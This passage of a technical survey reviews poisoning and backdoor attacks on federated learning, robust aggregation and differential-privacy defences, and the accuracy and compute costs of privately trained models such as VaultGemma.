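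### How many clients an attacker could control

Most experiments assume that the attacker controls a substantial share of the clients, often 20%, which would be 200,000 phones in a system with a million. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that such assumptions are unrealistic for production systems, where an attacker could compromise only a few clients, and that simple defences are enough. They also thought that coordinating updates from so many hacked devices would be too costly and too easy to detect.

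*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) rejects that conclusion, which it summarises as the claim that federated averaging alone is sufficient. It accepts that coordination is impractical and proposes an attack that doesn't need it. Malware on each compromised device forges an update using only what that device can access, including the shared model from each round. The attack uses no communication between the devices and no knowledge of the server's defence.

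They describe how this might happen to a phone keyboard through a malicious app or a compromised software update, and cite malware that has spread silently to many phones. The scenario is hypothetical, and none of the malware they cite was designed to attack federated learning. The attack requires no coordination, but someone still has to infect the phones.

An attacker can also create fake clients by running many simulated phones on a few computers, which is much cheaper than hacking real ones. Mouri and colleagues expect servers that verify their clients to catch many of these fakes.

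An attacker's influence depends heavily on the share of clients they control. Suppose an attacker has infected 1,000 of a million phones and the server picks 500 at random for each round. About 61% of rounds will include no infected phone, and a round with 25 infected phones (5%) will practically never occur. If the server clips updates, a single phone can move the average by at most 1/500 of the clipping limit. With plain averaging and no clipping, one phone could still overwrite the model.

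### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Mouri and colleagues tested their attack on six datasets, usually with 20% of clients malicious. The aim was to make the model less accurate in general. On handwritten digits, where models reached about 95% without an attack, accuracy fell by these amounts:

| Defence | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| FLAME | 79 |
| Trimmed mean | 15 |
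| Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates instead of one | 13 |
| Median | 12 |
| FLTrust, which compares updates with one computed on the server's own trusted data | 7 |

The older, simpler rules limited the damage much better than FLAME, a more elaborate defence from 2022. With only 5% of clients malicious, the attack defeated FLAME and four other defences. The lowest share tested was 1%, which would be 10,000 phones in a system with a million. The results therefore show what an attacker with many clients could do, but not whether anyone could get that many.

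*Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) reports attacks by one malicious client out of ten. The client planted a backdoor triggered by a small white square in the corner of an image. It kept its updates close to the shared model, and adjusted how close based on whether its earlier updates seemed to have taken effect. The table compares this attack with an ordinary backdoor attack on CIFAR-10.

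| Defence | Success of ordinary attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | Not tested |
| Krum | 3% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 1% | 83% |
| Trimmed mean | 23% | 37% |
| Median | 18% | 29% |

Krum stopped the ordinary attack almost completely, but against the adaptive one it was worse than no defence. Krum uses only one client's update per round, so when it picks the attacker's, it ignores all the honest clients. Averaging would have given the attacker a tenth of the weight. The median does not choose between whole clients, and the adaptive attack gained much less against it. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the adaptive attack had a 20% success rate against the median, slightly below the ordinary attack's 24%.

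McGaughey and colleagues tried three ways of measuring closeness and reported the best one for each defence. An attacker who did not know the defence would have to guess which measure to use, and some guesses failed. One measure had almost no success against Krum. The clients all had similar data, so the tests do not show how the attack would work among clients that differ as much as real hospitals do.

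The two papers make it hard to recommend any of the older rules. Mouri and colleagues suggest Multi-Krum when the server has no trusted data and fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. But in the backdoor tests, a single malicious client out of ten got past Multi-Krum most of the time. Their advice may be sound for attacks on overall accuracy, but it does not hold for backdoors.

### Newer defences

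Fenaux and colleagues explain these failures by how far a malicious update lies from the honest ones. Filters and clipping stop updates that are far away. An attacker can stay close, but the backdoor is then weak enough that some further training on clean data can erase it. Further training alone is not enough, because an attacker who faces no filter can plant a backdoor too firmly for it to remove. They therefore combined both kinds of defence.

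They tested the combination on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knows the defence and sees all the honest updates before sending its own. A real attacker would know far less, so the test is deliberately harsh. They counted a defence as broken if the backdoor worked at least half the time. FLAME filters updates by direction, clips them and adds noise, while Multi-Metrics keeps the 30% of updates that score best on three measures of similarity.

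| Defence | Attackers needed out of 20, alone | Attackers needed with further training added | Backdoor success with further training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 1 | 4 | 68% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 85% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 27% with 8 attackers |
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 14% with 8 attackers |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 36% with 8 attackers |

The last three combinations also withstood the older attacks by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. With eight attackers, model replacement succeeded 22% of the time against the version with Krum and less than 4% of the time against the other two.

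A backdoor that works 36% of the time would still be useful to someone who can try it on several images, although Fenaux and colleagues call the three combinations undefeated. Models with the combined defences were 75% to 80% accurate, about 5 to 10 points below an undefended model. The attacker knew about the filter, but the researchers did not design a new attack for the combination. They argued instead that the best attack against the filter must also be the best against the combination. That is plausible under their theory, but other researchers have not yet tested it with their own attacks.

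The server also needs clean data for the further training. The researchers used 2,000 images, fewer than the average client held. FLTrust has a similar requirement, and the data must be representative. When Mouri and colleagues skewed the trusted data towards some types of shopper, the accuracy of a model trained on purchase records fell from 74% to 62%.

Zhang and colleagues' method, EnCAgg, needs no clean data on the server because it assumes that at least two clients are known to be honest. It reduces each update to two numbers and groups nearby updates. It then keeps the group around the known honest clients, along with some scattered updates close enough to it. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, as a range over three attacks that aim to reduce accuracy. The malicious clients could behave honestly in some rounds to avoid suspicion.

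| Rule | No attack | Up to 10% malicious | Up to 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 82% | 37–43% | 6–17% |
| Median | 62% | 32–47% | 10–17% |
| Krum | 73% | 71–74% | 11–17% |
| FLTrust | 81% | 53–80% | 19–79% |
| EnCAgg | 82% | 81–82% | 80–82% |

Most rules fail when 60% of clients are malicious because they rely on an honest majority. EnCAgg doesn't, because it evaluates the other clients by comparison with those already trusted. FLTrust seemed much less dependable in these tests than in those by Mouri and colleagues. It lost about 25 points under two of the attacks, with only two malicious clients.

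Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack designed to get past EnCAgg. With 10% of clients malicious, accuracy was 97.5% with EnCAgg and 95.5% with plain averaging, so the attack was too weak to be much of a test. With 60% malicious, accuracy was 94.7% with EnCAgg and 73.1% with plain averaging, which is better evidence that EnCAgg works. All these attacks aimed at overall accuracy, so how well EnCAgg resists an adaptive backdoor is still unknown.

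### Many phones or a few institutions

When federated learning runs on phones, the attacker's main difficulty is controlling enough of them, because each round includes so many that clipping can make any one phone nearly harmless. EnCAgg, however, would need some phones that the operator controls or has checked, because the server usually receives an update from each phone only once.

When the participants are institutions, a single attacker is a large share of the total. One bank out of ten is 10%, which is enough for the attack in *Stealth by Conformity*. Mouri and colleagues consider coordinated attacks unrealistic in this setting, because the attacker would have to break into several well-guarded organisations. Yet most of their own experiments simulate institutions and make 20% of them malicious, which raises the same difficulty. A single dishonest or hacked member seems more plausible.

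Institutions are also more likely to have unusual data for good reasons, so excluding their updates automatically is riskier. With three hospitals, Krum's guarantee does not apply, since it needs at least five clients to handle one attacker. The median works with three, but it drops the highest and lowest values for every parameter, and so loses much of what the hospitals joined to share. In a group that small, it makes more sense to ask the hospital about a strange update than to discard it automatically.

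## Whether the three defences can be combined

The benefits of noise, detection and federated learning do not simply add up, although security guidance lists the three side by side. Noise and federated learning work together, and Google has used both to train its phone keyboard. Detection is harder to add because a detector looks for differences between clients, which secure aggregation hides and noise blurs.

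### Who adds the noise

In federated training, each client can clip its whole update to a maximum length, and either the server or the clients then add noise. With central noise, a trusted server sums the updates and adds one random draw of noise to the total. With local noise, each client adds its own draw before sending its update, so the server never receives an exact update.

If each draw has a standard deviation of s, central noise adds one draw to the total, so the average over n clients contains noise with standard deviation s / n. Local noise adds n independent draws, whose sum has standard deviation √n × s, so the noise in the average has standard deviation s / √n, which is √n times as large. The table shows both for s = 1.

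| Clients | Central noise in the average | Local noise in the average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 6,500 | 0.00015 | 0.012 | 81 |

A developer using local noise would need 6,500², or about 42 million, clients to get an average as accurate as 6,500 clients get with central noise. Three hospitals lose little accuracy by choosing local noise, but only because central noise is already so large in such a small group.

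The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit describes a compromise by Kairouz and colleagues in which each client adds a small share of the noise. If each of 6,500 clients adds noise with standard deviation s / 81, the total noise has standard deviation s, the same as a trusted server would add. Each client's noise is too small to protect its own update, so the method also needs secure aggregation to hide it. If a third of the clients add no noise, the standard deviation is only 0.82 × s and the privacy guarantee weakens. The team Scarlet Pets used a variant of this method in a winning entry for a UK–US prize.

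### Google's keyboard

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty models that Google trained with central noise and deployed in its Gboard keyboard. The models, which have only about 2 to 6 million parameters, suggest the next word or rank possible corrections. By 2023, all of Gboard's neural next-word prediction models had a differential privacy guarantee, and Google said it would require one for every future neural language model in the keyboard.

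The privacy guarantee covers everything that one device contributes. Xu and colleagues state it with a measure called ρ, which ranged from 0.2 to 2. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the standard conversion, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)), gives an ε of about 4.5 to 15.6. Under the μ measure, an attacker who accepts 1% false positives could correctly identify at most about 5% of the participating devices under the strongest guarantee (ρ = 0.2) and 37% under the weakest (ρ = 2).

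Google could not simply use DP-SGD, whose privacy proof relies on choosing each batch at random, because the server has little control over which phones are available. Xu and colleagues used DP-FTRL, which adds noise to blocks of rounds. For example, the total of the first seven rounds can be built from rounds 1–4, rounds 5–6 and round 7, so it contains three draws of noise instead of seven. Each update falls into several blocks, so each draw has to be larger, but the privacy proof no longer depends on random selection.

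Including more phones in each round allowed more noise to be added with little effect on accuracy. A model trained with 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier (σ in the earlier examples) of 0.54 was about as accurate as one trained with 6,500 phones per round and a multiplier of 7. The noise in the average was about the same, since 0.54 / 500 is about equal to 7 / 6,500. But the noise in the total was about 13 times as large with 6,500 phones, so it hid each phone's contribution much better.

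The guarantee also depends on how often each phone takes part. If each round uses 6,500 phones out of a million, it takes about 153 rounds to use them all, so one phone may contribute 20 times in 3,000 rounds. A timer on each phone makes it wait before it can join again. With a 24-hour wait, phones training the model for Spanish in Spain missed at least 313 rounds between contributions. Starting from a model already trained on public web pages also cut training by about 1,000 rounds.

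Central noise protects people from anyone who studies the finished model, but not from the server, which sees the updates before it adds the noise. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) showed that an attacker could recover the words people typed, and often whole sentences, from federated training of Gboard's next-word model, and that local noise did not stop the attack. Google had also used secure aggregation to train two of the models described in 2023.

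Trusted hardware could let phones check what the server does. Some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot look into, and they can sign a statement of exactly which program is running there. A phone could refuse to send its update unless the signed statement identifies a program that adds the noise and deletes the updates. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues wrote in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) that such hardware might play a larger role in keyboard features based on generative AI. Users would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the published program instead of the server's operator.

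### Detecting attacks in updates the server cannot see

Robust aggregation compares clients' updates, so it fails if the server has only masked updates. In the earlier example, three clients held 3, 5 and 9 and sent 15, 80 and 22. The median of the masked numbers is 22, which is unrelated to the true median of 5. If the third client changes its 9 to 70, the total rises from 17 to 78, but the server cannot identify which client caused the increase.

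Clipping becomes unreliable too, because only the client can do it. In the secure version of Google's method, each phone clips its own update, and the published algorithm includes no server check that it has done so. The sums can hold 6,500 updates at the limit before they wrap around. A hacked phone that ignored the limit could therefore shift a parameter's total by as much as thousands of honest phones together.

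One remedy is to make each client prove that its hidden update is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 15 and the client's number is 9, which is 1001 in binary. The client hides each of the four digits in a cryptographic commitment, which it cannot alter afterwards. It then proves, without revealing the digits, that each is a 0 or a 1 and that together they form the number it submitted. Four binary digits cannot exceed 15, so the server learns only that the number is within the limit. However, the computation grows with the number of parameters, and the proof only enforces clipping. In the earlier example with five clients, it would stop an attacker from sending 100 but not 1.3.

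The server can also divide the clients into random groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and compare the group totals. This reveals more than a single overall total does, and an attacker can reconstruct more from a sum over few clients. Larger groups protect clients' privacy better but are more likely to include a malicious client. If 10% of clients are malicious, about 41% of groups of five contain at least one, so most group totals are unaffected. In groups of ten the share is 65%, and taking the median of the totals may no longer help. Fenaux and colleagues defeated one such rule, the median of means, with two malicious clients out of 20.

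Trusted hardware would let a detector examine every update inside a sealed area and release only the filtered average. This allows the most thorough checks, because the detector can run any test. But anyone who breaks into the sealed area gets all the updates at once.

### A flaw in a scheme that claimed both

Other designs rely on two servers that do not collude. Each holds half of a decryption key, so neither can read an update alone, but together they can calculate how similar two encrypted updates are. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, found a serious flaw in one such scheme, ShieldFL.

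ShieldFL compares each client's gradient with the combined gradient from the previous round. The first server adds random noise to both while they are still encrypted, and the second server decrypts the noisy versions and calculates their similarity. The flaw is that the first server adds the same noise to both gradients, so subtracting one from the other removes it. If a client's gradient is 3, the previous combined gradient is 4 and the noise is 50, the second server gets 53 and 54 and can calculate that the client's gradient is 1 below the combined one. Every client receives the combined gradient during normal training, so if any client shares it with the second server, that server can calculate every client's gradient exactly.

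Using different noise for the two gradients would hide the difference, but Wu and colleagues say this would make the similarity score wrong. Their own scheme calculates with the encrypted gradients first and adds noise only to the results, so the second server never decrypts a noisy gradient. It also needs two exchanges between the servers instead of four. The first server still learns each client's similarity score, and the protection fails if the servers collude. If only one server deviates from the protocol, the updates stay private but the filtering may be wrong.

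Wu and colleagues also report that other researchers had found leaks in two more schemes of this kind, PEFL and LSFL. Given these leaks, any scheme that claims to provide both privacy and detection needs an independent check, including the new one.

### How noise weakens robust aggregation

If each client adds noise to its update before sending it, the server can see and compare the noisy updates without cryptography. But the noise also makes honest updates differ more from each other, so a malicious one is harder to spot. Uneven data across clients causes the same problem.

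Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, worked out how this depends on the size of the model. The standard proof that a robust rule works requires:

spread of the honest gradients / length of the true gradient ≤ k

The spread is a standard deviation that covers all the parameters together. k depends on the rule and on the share of attackers. For a rule that averages the most tightly clustered updates, k is about 0.42 when 5 of 11 clients are malicious.

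Noise of the same size on each of d parameters has a total length proportional to √d. Noise of 0.01 per parameter has a total length of about 0.08 in a model with 69 parameters and about 51 in ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million. Clipping keeps the length of the true gradient below a fixed limit whatever the size of the model, so in a large model the noise is much larger than the gradient.

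A client can add less noise if it first averages more records, because each record then affects the average less and is easier to hide. The share of attackers that the aggregation rule can withstand shrinks as the model grows, unless the batch grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of model parameters. For ResNet-50, this means more than 5,000 records per client at every step.

Guerraoui and colleagues tested this with a 69-parameter model that recognises phishing websites, trained by 11 clients. With batches of 50, the model learned well with either noise or five attackers alone, but the robust rule protected it noticeably less when both were present. With batches of 500, it learned well even with both. They conclude that the two defences are not strictly incompatible but are hard to reconcile in practice. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rule that fails it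 might still work.

### The tradeoff between privacy, robustness and accuracy

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, replaced that condition with a bound on the error of any method. They assume that:

- the server follows the rules but tries to learn about the clients' records, so each client has to protect its own messages
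- the privacy unit is one record
- fewer than half of the clients are malicious, and the server does not know which

There are n clients, of which f are malicious, and each holds m records. The model has d parameters, and G measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ. The error is the amount by which the model's average loss on the honest clients' data exceeds the lowest possible. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is at least:

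d / (ε² × n × m²) + (f / n) × 1 / (ε² × m²) + (f / n) × G²

The left-hand term comes from privacy alone, the right-hand term comes from robustness alone, and the middle term is what combining them adds. Suppose there are 100 clients with 1,000 records each, 10 of the clients are malicious, and d = 1,000,000, ε = 1 and G = 1.

| Cost | Size in this example |
|---|---|
| Privacy alone | 0.01 |
| Extra cost of having both | 0.0000001 |
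| Robustness alone | 0.1 |

The extra cost is negligible here because it equals the cost of privacy multiplied by f / d, and a model nearly always has more parameters than there are attackers. This is much more encouraging than the 2021 result. Giving each client ten times as many records would divide the cost of privacy and the extra cost by 100, but would not reduce the cost of robustness.

However, Allouah and colleagues reach the bound only with a new rule that is too slow for large groups. It checks every set of n − f clients and chooses the one whose updates vary least in any direction. With 10 attackers among 100 clients, it must check about 17 trillion sets. The best guarantee for the ordinary median multiplies the middle term by d. In this example, that raises the term from 0.0000001 to 0.1, which is ten times the term for privacy alone.

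The proof that no method can do better uses a simple loss function and a very small ε, below about 0.007 for clients like these, although a looser version avoids the restriction on ε. The proof that the new rule reaches the bound covers strongly convex problems, in which the error has a single lowest point, such as logistic regression with a small penalty on large parameters. It does not cover neural networks, and it assumes that no gradient exceeds a fixed length. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) proposes a method that does not need this limit on gradients.

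### With a trusted server

When the server adds the noise, robust aggregation can require much more of it. Suppose five clients send 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. If one of them changes its 0 to a 1, the average moves from 0.4 to 0.6, but the median moves from 0 to 1. The server therefore needs five times as much noise to hide that client's change in the median as in the average. With 101 clients, it could need 101 times as much.

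In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) reduce this effect by blending each client's update with the server's published result from the previous round. If the old result makes up 90% of the blend, a client's new update has a tenth of its usual influence, so the server can add less noise. The privacy guarantee protects a client's entire dataset. They prove that if f of the n clients are malicious, the privacy penalty grows by about f / n of its ordinary size, which is always less than half. They also prove that their method achieves the best possible error for strongly convex problems, up to constant factors.

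Trusting the server therefore makes it easier to have both privacy and robustness. Xiang and colleagues consider such trust realistic in healthcare and finance, where the law can hold the server's operator accountable. Allouah and colleagues disagree, because organisations in those fields must keep control of their data at every stage. Cryptography could in principle provide both privacy and robustness without a trusted server. Xiang and colleagues say it requires too much computation when combined with robust aggregation, but Wu and colleagues consider their two-server scheme efficient.

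### Poisoning tests with noise

*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) gives an example of how much noise can undo. It uses the F1 score to measure how well a model under attack detects a rare class. The score has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Training method | F1 score |
|---|---|
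| Averaging, no attack | 0.722 |
| Averaging, under attack | 0.030 |
| Averaging and noise, under attack | 0.024 |
| Robust aggregation, under attack | 0.393 |
| Robust aggregation and noise, under attack | 0.119 |

Noise alone did not help against this attack, and adding it to robust aggregation removed about 70% of the score that robust aggregation had achieved. The robust rule was a trimmed mean, which sorts the clients' values, and noise scrambles their order. The combination clearly outperformed noise alone only when ε was above about 10.

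Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, tested local noise with 20 clients and three datasets of small images. The attackers aimed to make the model useless overall rather than plant a backdoor. With plain averaging, two malicious clients raised the error rate on clothing images from 22% to 90%, the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes. They did this while still adding the required noise to their own updates.

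Robust aggregation raised the number of attackers needed. Wang and colleagues then designed attacks that keep malicious updates within the range of the honest ones. Against Multi-Krum and two of the three noise methods, these attacks pushed the error rate above 60% when 15% of clients were malicious, and close to 80% when 20% were. They make the strong assumption that attackers can intercept all the honest clients' noisy updates.

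The remaining noise method lets a client report only one of two fixed values for each parameter. The client chooses between them at random, with odds that depend on the true value. An attacker who sends anything else is easy to detect. Combined with Multi-Krum, this method withstood attacks on the two simpler image sets until 20% to 25% of clients were malicious. On colour photographs, it failed when 5% to 10% were malicious.

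Lowering ε, which strengthens privacy, made the attacks easier. When Wang and colleagues set it to 0.75 for the two more vulnerable methods, 5% to 10% of clients could do severe damage despite robust aggregation. The noise itself may cause part of that damage, since heavy noise can stop a model from learning even without an attack. With the two-value method, training on one image set worked at ε = 0.674 and failed completely at 0.673. The settings that produced usable models often provided little privacy, with an ε of 13 for the simpler images and 85 for colour photographs under the other two methods.

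## What noise costs in accuracy and computing

When a few clients train a model on small datasets, adding enough noise for a strong privacy guarantee can stop the model from learning at all. A developer with far more data and computing power can reduce the effect of the noise. Google has tried this with a language model called VaultGemma.

### A language model trained with noise from the start

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained all of the model's 1 billion parameters with DP-SGD, on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles that it had used for an earlier model, Gemma 2. The privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Its privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words.

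The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in percent, with those of two models trained without noise.

| Test | Random guessing | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (hard school science questions) | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
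| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge, no options given) | About 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 by between 3 and 29 points. The gap is widest on TriviaQA, which tests recall of particular facts.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, rates it about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. A comparison with GPT-2, which dates from 2019, roughly supports this, since each model scores higher on three of the six tests they share. However, GPT-2's ARC-C score looks doubtful because it is higher than Gemma 3's, even though GPT-2 scores 20 points lower than Gemma 3 on the easier questions.

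The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 reflects more than the effect of noise. Gemma 3 belongs to a later generation with a different architecture and training recipe, while VaultGemma mostly follows Gemma 2. Isolating the effect of noise would require a version of VaultGemma trained without it, on the same data and with the same computing power, and the technical report includes no such model.

To test for memorisation, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They also counted near-copies that differed by up to 10%. Every Gemma model trained without noise reproduced some of the text, but VaultGemma, which was trained with noise, reproduced none that they could detect.

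That test mostly covered text that appears only once or a few times, where the guarantee is strongest. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate privacy unit. By the simple calculation, text that appears in seven sequences has an ε of 14, which is a weaker guarantee. Copies on other websites weaken the protection further.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested VaultGemma on repeated text instead. They used about 15,000 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text, and have only one continuation there. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama-3.2-1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. Google has not published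 VaultGemma's training data, so outsiders cannot confirm which of these passages it contained. The result does not contradict the guarantee, which gives little protection to text with many copies.

Google called VaultGemma the largest open model trained entirely with differential privacy, and no larger one seems to have appeared since. Sinha still cited it in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (June 2026) as proof that the method works at production scale.

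### Why private training needs huge batches

DP-SGD divides the same amount of noise by the batch size, so a larger batch dilutes it.

VaultGemma's noise multiplier, σ, was 0.614. Each parameter therefore received noise with a standard deviation of 0.614 × C, where C is the clipping limit. Over a billion parameters, the total length of the noise is:

0.614 × C × √1,000,000,000 ≈ 19,400 × C

The batch held about 518,000 sequences, and dividing the noise by that number reduces its length to about 0.04 × C, or 4% of the clipping limit. With the same multiplier and a batch of 1,000, the noise would be about 19 times as long as the limit, while the average of the clipped gradients cannot be longer than the limit.

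A model can still learn when the noise is larger than the gradient. The noise points in a new random direction at every step and partly cancels out, while the useful part of the gradient keeps pointing in much the same direction. But cancelling the noise takes many steps, and each one uses more of the privacy budget.

A smaller batch needs slightly less noise for the same ε, because the program uses each sequence less often. This reduction is far too small to get back to 4% with a batch of 1,000. That would take a multiplier of about 0.001, and any sequence in a batch would then stand out clearly in the sum.

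Ordinary training doesn't have this problem. Up to a certain batch size, a model learns about as much from many steps on small batches as from a few steps on large ones, given the same total number of records, so developers can choose the batch size that suits their hardware.

VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps. Each step used 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so the model processed about 53 trillion tokens in total, or roughly four passes through the data.

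### How to divide the computing budget

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can use it for a larger model, larger batches or more training steps. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out the best way to divide it. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, using 18 levels of noise, and recorded how the error changed during training.

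The experiments used batches of 1,024 throughout. A run with little noise stood in for a run with more noise and a larger batch, on the assumption that the error depends on the noise left after dividing by the batch size. This shortcut probably understates the benefit of large batches, because it leaves out the steadier gradients that come from averaging more text.

The usual advice for ordinary training is to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For private training with an ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues found that the best ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter. The best private model is therefore much smaller than the best ordinary one trained with the same amount of computing, with about 100 million parameters instead of 10 billion at 10²² arithmetic operations.

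VaultGemma fits this pattern, with about 53,000 tokens per parameter. A standard estimate of the computing needed for training is 6 × parameters × tokens, which comes to about 3.2 × 10²³ operations for VaultGemma. Under the 20-token rule, the same number of operations would train an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters:

6 × 50 billion × (20 × 50 billion) = 3 × 10²³

By this measure, Google could have used the same computing power to train a model 50 times as large without the guarantee. The comparison is a little unfair, since developers often train small models for longer than the rule advises because small models are cheaper to run.

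Computing power cannot make up for a lack of data. With ε = 1 and one text sequence from each of 100 million people, the error stops falling at about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Reducing it further takes more people's data or a larger ε. Either change has little effect without larger batches, which need more computing, so data, ε and computing power have to grow together. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well would take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

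Choosing the wrong division wastes computing and hurts performance. In one comparison with 10 million sequences, a large model trained on batches of 1,295, close to what the ordinary rule recommends, performed very poorly at most values of ε. The best division matched the strongest of three fixed configurations with a fifth of the computing.

Weakening the guarantee to ε = 1,000 leaves no meaningful protection against membership inference, yet the best ratio of text to parameters was still closer to the one for ε = 1 than to the one for ordinary training.

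All these experiments used models smaller than VaultGemma and a different training task. But Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues used a refined version of the same method to plan VaultGemma, and the model's final error was within 1% of the prediction.

### Separate gradients and random batches

Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch, which AI chips compute very efficiently. DP-SGD has to clip each record's gradient before adding it to the others, so it needs every gradient separately. For a model with a billion parameters, each gradient contains a billion numbers and takes up 4 gigabytes at 32 bits per number.

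Google trained VaultGemma on 2,048 of its own AI chips. Each chip could handle only four sequences at a time, so it ran the calculation 64 times before every update. Each update could therefore include up to 2,048 × 4 × 64 = 524,288 sequences, slightly more than the average batch.

DP-SGD picks the sequences for each batch at random, so batch size varies from step to step. Chips work fastest when the size stays the same, so Google's program fills short batches with blank entries and trims long ones, and the privacy calculation takes this into account. The blanks made up less than 2% of each batch, and the data loaded about as fast as usual. This let Google keep the random selection that Abadi and colleagues had replaced with shuffling.

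Google also kept the sequences short to save computing power for larger batches. This also limits users, because VaultGemma accepts at most 1,024 tokens of input, according to Google's information page for the model, *vaultgemma 1b*.

Differentially private training has become easier to program. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes open-source software that handles clipping, noise, batch selection, privacy accounting and audits. Google used parts of the software for VaultGemma.

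### What fine-tuning with noise costs

Developers are more likely to add noise when fine-tuning an existing language model on sensitive data than when training one from scratch. Noor and colleagues, whose audit recovered no planted phone numbers or email addresses from privately fine-tuned models, also measured how well those models performed on three tasks. The first was to sort news stories into four topics. The second was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, where guessing scores 33%. The third was to list every personal detail in a passage, and the table counts only answers that were entirely correct.

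| Task | Model | No noise | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | LLaMA-3.2-1B | 90.1% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 92.6% | 87.1% | 87.2% | 87.4% |
| | Gemma-3-1B | 91.6% | 85.8% | 86.0% | 86.2% |
| | VaultGemma-1B | 90.7% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 83.9% |
| Sentence pairs | LLaMA-3.2-1B | 79.5% | 46.2% | 47.2% | 48.3% |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 87.2% | 78.9% | 79.2% | 79.6% |
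| | Gemma-3-1B | 80.6% | 72.0% | 72.4% | 72.9% |
| | VaultGemma-1B | 59.9% | 36.3% | 36.7% | 37.7% |
| Personal details | LLaMA-3.2-1B | 94.6% | 44.2% | 45.9% | 47.3% |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 97.7% | 84.8% | 86.3% | 86.9% |
| | Gemma-3-1B | 95.0% | 68.0% | 69.7% | 72.7% |
| | VaultGemma-1B | 92.2% | 59.5% | 61.3% | 62.8% |

The accuracy loss depends far more on the model and task than on ε. On the sentence pairs, LLaMA lost 32 points at ε = 5 and Gemma-2 lost 8. Raising ε from 3 to 8 recovered about 2 points or less on the first two tasks and at most 5 on the third. A developer who has already accepted noise therefore loses little accuracy by choosing the stronger guarantee of ε = 3.

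Accuracy also depends on the training settings. For these runs, Noor and colleagues chose settings that suited each model. In a separate set of runs, they gave the private and ordinary versions of each model the same settings, including a batch of only 64 examples, and VaultGemma's accuracy on news topics at ε = 5 was 47.8% instead of 83.3%. The noise caused this loss, because a batch of 64 dilutes it very little. Clipping was not the cause, since clipping alone left accuracy on the first two tasks about the same or raised it, by nearly 10 points for VaultGemma on the sentence pairs.

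Noise can also reduce the accuracy of a small model trained from scratch. *Preserving the privacy of AI training data*, by researchers at Amazon, reports that a network for reading handwritten letters scored 90% without noise, 82% at ε = 3 and 78% at ε = 1.5. It adds that larger models lose less accuracy to noise. That is plausible for large models pretrained on public data, which is the case NIST describes in the guidance it cites. For models trained from scratch, however, McKenna and colleagues found that noise makes smaller models the better choice.

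### Factual errors

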